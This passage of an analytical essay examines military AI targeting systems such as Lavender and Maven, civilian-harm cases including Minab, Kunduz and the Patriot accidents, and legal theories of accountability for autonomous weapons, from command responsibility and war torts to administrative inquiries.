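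For this reason Wolf thinks the duty to verify covers every stage, from deciding which kinds of people are lawful targets to finding the individual at the moment of attack. A force can measure the error rate before using the system, choose better signs, raise the threshold or have operators check facts that the software hasn't used. A mistake at one stage can also undo the care taken at another. For example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because it mistook the embassy for a different building.

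Where's Daddy raises a separate difficulty for Margulies, because better awareness of the situation helps civilians only if the people who have it use it to protect them. Knowing where a man is could let an attacker strike when he is away from his family. But Wolf observes that attacking him at home, as the magazine described, would appear to maximise the harm to others.

### Undue trust and faster targeting

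A person who checks a machine's proposals may also come to trust them too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Wolf doubts that an operator could, in the time available, retrace how a complex system reached its result. The operator may be able to do only a plausibility test, which means looking at some of the data and asking whether the proposal looks right. How well this works probably depends on the operator's training, working hours and available time, and on how easy the system is to understand.

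Automation bias complicates Margulies's remedy for confirmation bias. An operator who sees a name on a target list already has a belief to confirm, and if a second program is added to monitor the operator, the operator may just trust that program too much instead. Giving operators independent evidence and training them with examples of wrong proposals, including ones caused by biased data, would help more. Wolf describes software trained where most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. If a force then used it where civilians also belonged to the first group, it could mark many of them as fighters.

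Software that speeds up the work on each target lets a force check each one more carefully or attack more of them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that reports from Gaza don't fit the claim that AI reduces civilian harm, and that using it to speed up targeting encourages reliance on unverified output. They still think AI could improve matters if armed forces constrained it properly. In their view, Lavender could in principle pass a weapons review, because the problem is mostly how a force uses such a system. They also note that Project Maven, an American programme, began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting, a change that may call for a new review.

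### Evidence from American strikes

The war with Iran has shown how fast targeting can become. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before. But former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

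On 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but AI's role remains unresolved.

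If Bloomberg's account is right, the Minab case supports Margulies's view of what a safeguard could do, but it is also evidence against assuming that forces will use it. Checking the age of an image is the simplest job for gatekeeper SAT. Lubin had warned that target lists prepared in advance need regular checks because a weapons store might later become a kindergarten. The case also fits Jensen and Hickey's argument well, since obtaining new images of a fixed building was surely feasible for the United States.

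An earlier case shows that additional information can lead to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, although detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

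Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
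| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These figures can't show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the policy on strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The increase in strikes explains much of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

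A force could therefore make each strike safer and still kill more civilians by attacking more often. The proportionality rule doesn't address this directly, because it requires commanders to weigh the expected harm of each attack separately. The duty of constant care may address it, since that duty covers military operations as a whole. A commander who sets a pace too fast for staff to check the software's proposals could breach that duty even before a strike goes wrong.

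## Who answers when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

If a soldier deliberately shoots a prisoner, a court martial can send him to prison. Since the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, the threat of punishing individuals has been one of the main ways to enforce the law of armed conflict, although prosecutions are rare. Laura Dickinson's chapter considers what happens to that threat when a machine chooses the target and nobody intended a crime. She argues that lawyers have concentrated on criminal trials and claims for compensation, and have overlooked the inquiries, discipline and internal reforms that governments already use, which she calls administrative accountability.

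People who demand accountability often don't specify what they want, so Dickinson borrows six questions from Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law: who is accountable, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effects if they fall short? In the prisoner's case, the soldier answers to the state for the killing, in a court that requires proof of intent, and may go to prison.

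When an autonomous weapon breaks the law, it is hard to determine who should answer for it. The weapon causes the harm but cannot be put on trial, and none of the people involved is an obvious candidate. A soldier may have failed to stop it in time, a programmer may have written the code that misread the scene, a company built it, and a commander approved its use. Each contributed something, but perhaps none of them chose the target or foresaw the mistake.

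### Criminal responsibility

Most war crimes require that a person acted wilfully, which Dickinson, following Crootof, takes to mean intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway without good reason. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack civilians clearly meets this test. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a war crime when a weapon attacks civilians but the people involved were careful, or careless without being reckless.

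Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how a machine can kill without anyone intending it. In the first, the Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, mistook a British aircraft for an anti-radar missile, and a separate system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The Patriot needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator gave it, killing the aircraft's crew. In the second, a Patriot detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operators believed the detection and put the battery in a ready state. Because the battery was in auto-fire mode, it shot down an F-18 without further approval. Paul Scharre, whose study of the accidents Dickinson uses, considers such failures "effectively inevitable" when forces operate complex systems in high-risk settings.

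Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for a subordinate's crime if he or she effectively controlled the subordinate, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps against it. The superior need not have wanted the crime. But Heather Roff points out that the doctrine assumes at least one person had a guilty mind, and a machine does not have one. On this view, a commander who carelessly supervises an autonomous weapon is not liable under the doctrine, because no subordinate has committed a crime.

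Jens Ohlin thinks this puts too much weight on the subordinate's state of mind. He traces the doctrine to Nuremberg, where the defendants had done harm through a bureaucracy, and argues that its leaders were responsible because they controlled it. He compares an autonomous weapon to such a bureaucracy, since a commander sets it to work but leaves the details to it, much as leaders leave details to officials' discretion. A commander who effectively controlled the weapon and had reason to know what it would do could then be guilty of what it did.

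Dickinson replies that effective control is hard to establish over a system that its own operators misunderstand, as the Patriot crews misunderstood theirs. Ohlin accepts that the commander must have been at least reckless, and that the law has not defined recklessness clearly. His comparison of the weapon to a subordinate works best where there has been a warning. Suppose a weapon has twice attacked ambulances in tests, and a commander who has read the results sends it into a city. The commander's own decision is reckless, whether or not the weapon counts as a subordinate. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, the comparison doesn't help, because no commander was reckless.

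In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes a human hierarchy, but later offers it as a key remedy that needs no new treaty. These claims are consistent only if courts first agree to treat a known defect in a weapon's software like a subordinate known to be a criminal.

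Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime either, so he thinks the accountability gap matters only if machines make it larger. Marta Bo replied in 2025, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, that nobody can make this comparison cleanly, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. Programmers and the workers who label training data, she notes, also shape an attack. She accepts that a gap already exists for human mistakes but denies that it has to remain.

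The gap may be wider than Dickinson's account suggests. According to Bo, war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, so recklessness would not be enough. She expects criminal law to move away from this standard, towards punishing people who knowingly ran a risk of harming civilians or who failed to supervise a system. Programmers and even the officials who review new weapons might then be liable. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

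Bo also identifies a danger in making failure to supervise a crime. As aircraft became more automated, pilots were still blamed for accidents even though machines had taken over control. Something similar could happen to operators of targeting software such as Lavender, who reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target. A court could convict an operator of failing to supervise without holding responsible whoever decided that twenty seconds was enough.

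### War torts and dynamic diligence

Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for serious violations by their autonomous weapons and would pay compensation. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, covers negligence as well as deliberate wrongs, and sometimes applies without any fault. Because it regulates activities that are valuable but dangerous, she considers it a better fit than criminal law for accidents with autonomous weapons. States can afford compensation and are better placed than an individual soldier to correct the problem. She thinks war torts would only clarify existing law, because states already answer for serious violations of the law of armed conflict.

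Dickinson asks what the proposal adds if that is so. It could add a good deal if states had to pay without proof of fault, because an attack that goes wrong through an unforeseeable malfunction may not break any rule. Her practical objection is harder to answer. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, its jurisdiction is limited, and states are often reluctant to sue each other. Victims who sue in national courts may find that the government or its contractors are immune. Mako adds that victims may be unable to get the evidence, especially if the weapon's design and training data are secret.

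Peter Margulies proposed a different answer, "dynamic diligence", in a 2017 handbook chapter. Hua (2020) explains in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that it began as a form of superior responsibility in which the weapon takes the subordinate's place. The weapon must request human review in riskier settings, such as a town, and people must be able to override it at any time. They need not override it if it performs at least as well as they would. Investigators can later check whether the weapon requested review and whether anyone could have stopped it.

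Hua objects that an override could lead to more deaths. In Hua's example, a weapon plans an attack that would kill ten civilians, and its supervisor switches to a target that looks safer. In the article, the second attack kills fewer than ten, which would prove the supervisor right, so the argument evidently works only if it kills more. Even with that correction, the supervisor could not have known at the time that the machine's choice was better. Removing the override would also remove the last person who could answer for a particular attack.

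### Administrative accountability

Dickinson finds a legal basis for her own answer in the Geneva Conventions. They require states to punish the most serious violations, called grave breaches, and to take the measures necessary to suppress all others. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Conventions, these measures may be administrative or disciplinary. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders responsible for preventing breaches, suppressing them where necessary, reporting them, and beginning disciplinary or criminal action where appropriate. The article applies to every breach, including those that are not war crimes.

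The United States has not joined the Protocol, though Dickinson says many of its provisions are arguably customary law. She is right to claim only that these texts can be read as requiring some administrative accountability, because they leave its form so open that a state might satisfy them by doing very little.

Most armed forces she describes already do more. A Pentagon directive in force when she wrote required American forces to report and investigate any suspected violation backed by credible information. The local commander usually makes the first inquiry. In the Army, a commander can then appoint an uninvolved officer to gather evidence under Regulation 15-6. Credible allegations of a war crime go to prosecutors. Inspectors general, who are official watchdogs, and committees of outside experts can also investigate.

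The penalties include reprimands, loss of pay or rank, short custody and removal from the service. An inquiry can also lead to changes in equipment, training or rules. It suits accidents with machines better than a trial does because investigators can examine the software, training and operator together without having to prove that anybody meant harm.

### The Patriot and Kunduz cases

Dickinson uses the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, to show how the process works, although it involved no autonomous weapon. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers. The intended target was a nearby site held by insurgents. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the aircraft had left early, before receiving the list. Its video link failed, and enemy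 fire disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Ground troops who couldn't see the target confirmed it. Senior officers had both the list and the hospital's coordinates but did not notice that they matched. Hospital staff contacted the American military during the attack, which did not stop immediately.

Mashaw's questions show how differently the American authorities handled Kunduz and the Patriot accidents.

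| Question | Patriot, 2003 | Kunduz, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Mainly the organisations behind the system | Sixteen service members, including a general, and the forces as an organisation |
| To whom? | The Pentagon | The chain of command and, less directly, the public |
| For what? | Shooting down two friendly aircraft | Destroying a protected hospital and killing 42 people |
| Through what process? | A task force of mostly non-military experts | An Army investigation under Regulation 15-6 |
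| By what standard? | How well the system had performed | Whether anyone had broken the law of war, and whether that was a war crime |
| With what effects? | Recommendations and significant reforms | Reprimands, removal from command, retraining and a review of rules |

Dickinson also says that Brigadier General David Edgington investigated the Patriot accidents and recommended that nobody be disciplined. But she says he found that a fighter pilot had rushed a decision to bomb. That doesn't fit a ground crew firing missiles at aircraft, so his inquiry probably concerned another incident. It is poor evidence of what happened to the Patriot operators.

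The Patriot accidents are also hard to place under "for what", because shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake does not usually violate the law of armed conflict. One advantage of Dickinson's approach is that an expert committee could still examine them. But the committee's findings were about making the system safer, and such findings can leave a bereaved family with no one to hold responsible.

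Investigators of the Kunduz attack concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes, so nobody faced criminal charges. Human rights organisations disagreed. The *New York Times* reported that the military had ruled out charges because the attack was unintentional. By Dickinson's account of the law, this reason is incomplete because a reckless attack can also be a war crime. The military needed to explain why it was not reckless to approve a target that nobody had checked against the no-strike list.

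Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the Kunduz inquiry for being closed. He wanted a court of inquiry, which could have met in public except when examining classified evidence. He also objected to letting commanders decide whether to prosecute. The general in charge of American forces in Afghanistan appointed the investigator and largely approved the report, although it faulted people under his command.

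Dickinson accepts that discretion, secrecy and doubts about independence weaken administrative accountability, but argues that governments can reform it. Australia has a more open system, in which boards of inquiry generally work in public and can compel civilian witnesses to testify. She suggests a Pentagon directive specifying which accidents with autonomous weapons fall under the law of armed conflict and what penalties may follow. She also argues that the media underrate both the existing penalties, which can damage a career, and the reforms that follow. She hopes regular inquiries will eventually create a group of experts inside government who take the law seriously.

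Her most practical argument is that these procedures exist and armed forces have used them, while there is no court for war torts. That is a good reason to improve the procedures, but it is less reassuring when the officials who control them don't want an answer.

### When an attack's effects are hidden

An inquiry also needs somebody to notice that something has gone wrong. This was easy at Kunduz because there were ruins and survivors. Laurie Blank's chapter considers technologies that hide an attack's effects, who carried it out, where it came from, or even that it happened. According to the Lieber Institute's abstract, she thinks these technologies may weaken the habit of judging attacks by their results.

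That would be an improvement in one way, because the law judges what an attacker expected. But reporters, families and commanders usually start asking questions because of visible harm. Without it, they would depend more on the attacker's own records, such as those showing what a weapon's sensors detected and what its operators saw. Mako recommends requiring AI systems to keep logs for this purpose. A log helps only if the force preserves it and lets an independent investigator read it.

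### American investigations since the book

After 2019, the United States strengthened its work on civilian harm and then cut it back. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a strategy in 2022 that called for closer study of the civilians near a target before an attack. In 2023 it opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies. The center was close to the group of experts Dickinson had hoped for.

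The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and fired inspectors general, who offer one of the few routes to an inquiry outside the chain of command. The centre survived in name, but Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The software may help nine people read more files, but it can't interview witnesses, and losing the database makes recurring mistakes harder to spot.

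The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), though the count excluded strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

The strike on the school in Minab has been the main test of what remains. Officials told Turse that the centre's staff were not allowed to investigate it. The Pentagon opened a separate inquiry in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a review of the intelligence behind it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late October, almost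 eight months after the strike. After the Kunduz strike, the public learned of the findings and the discipline in under seven months.

The UN mission that investigated Minab did publish its conclusions. It found that the United States had struck "clearly identifiable" civilian sites there and in the town of Lamerd, according to Zhang (2026), in *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. Zhang's headline calls the Minab strike a war crime, while EconoTimes reports only that the mission found grounds to believe it was one. The difference matters because proving a crime would require evidence of what particular people knew and intended, and the Pentagon probably holds much of that evidence. The UN mission also cannot discipline an American officer or change how American forces use their software.

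Congress has more influence. In July, lawmakers warned that the Pentagon might be breaking the law by cutting this work (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme, and Rose and Allam reported in August that the backlash might lead him to restore part of it (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).
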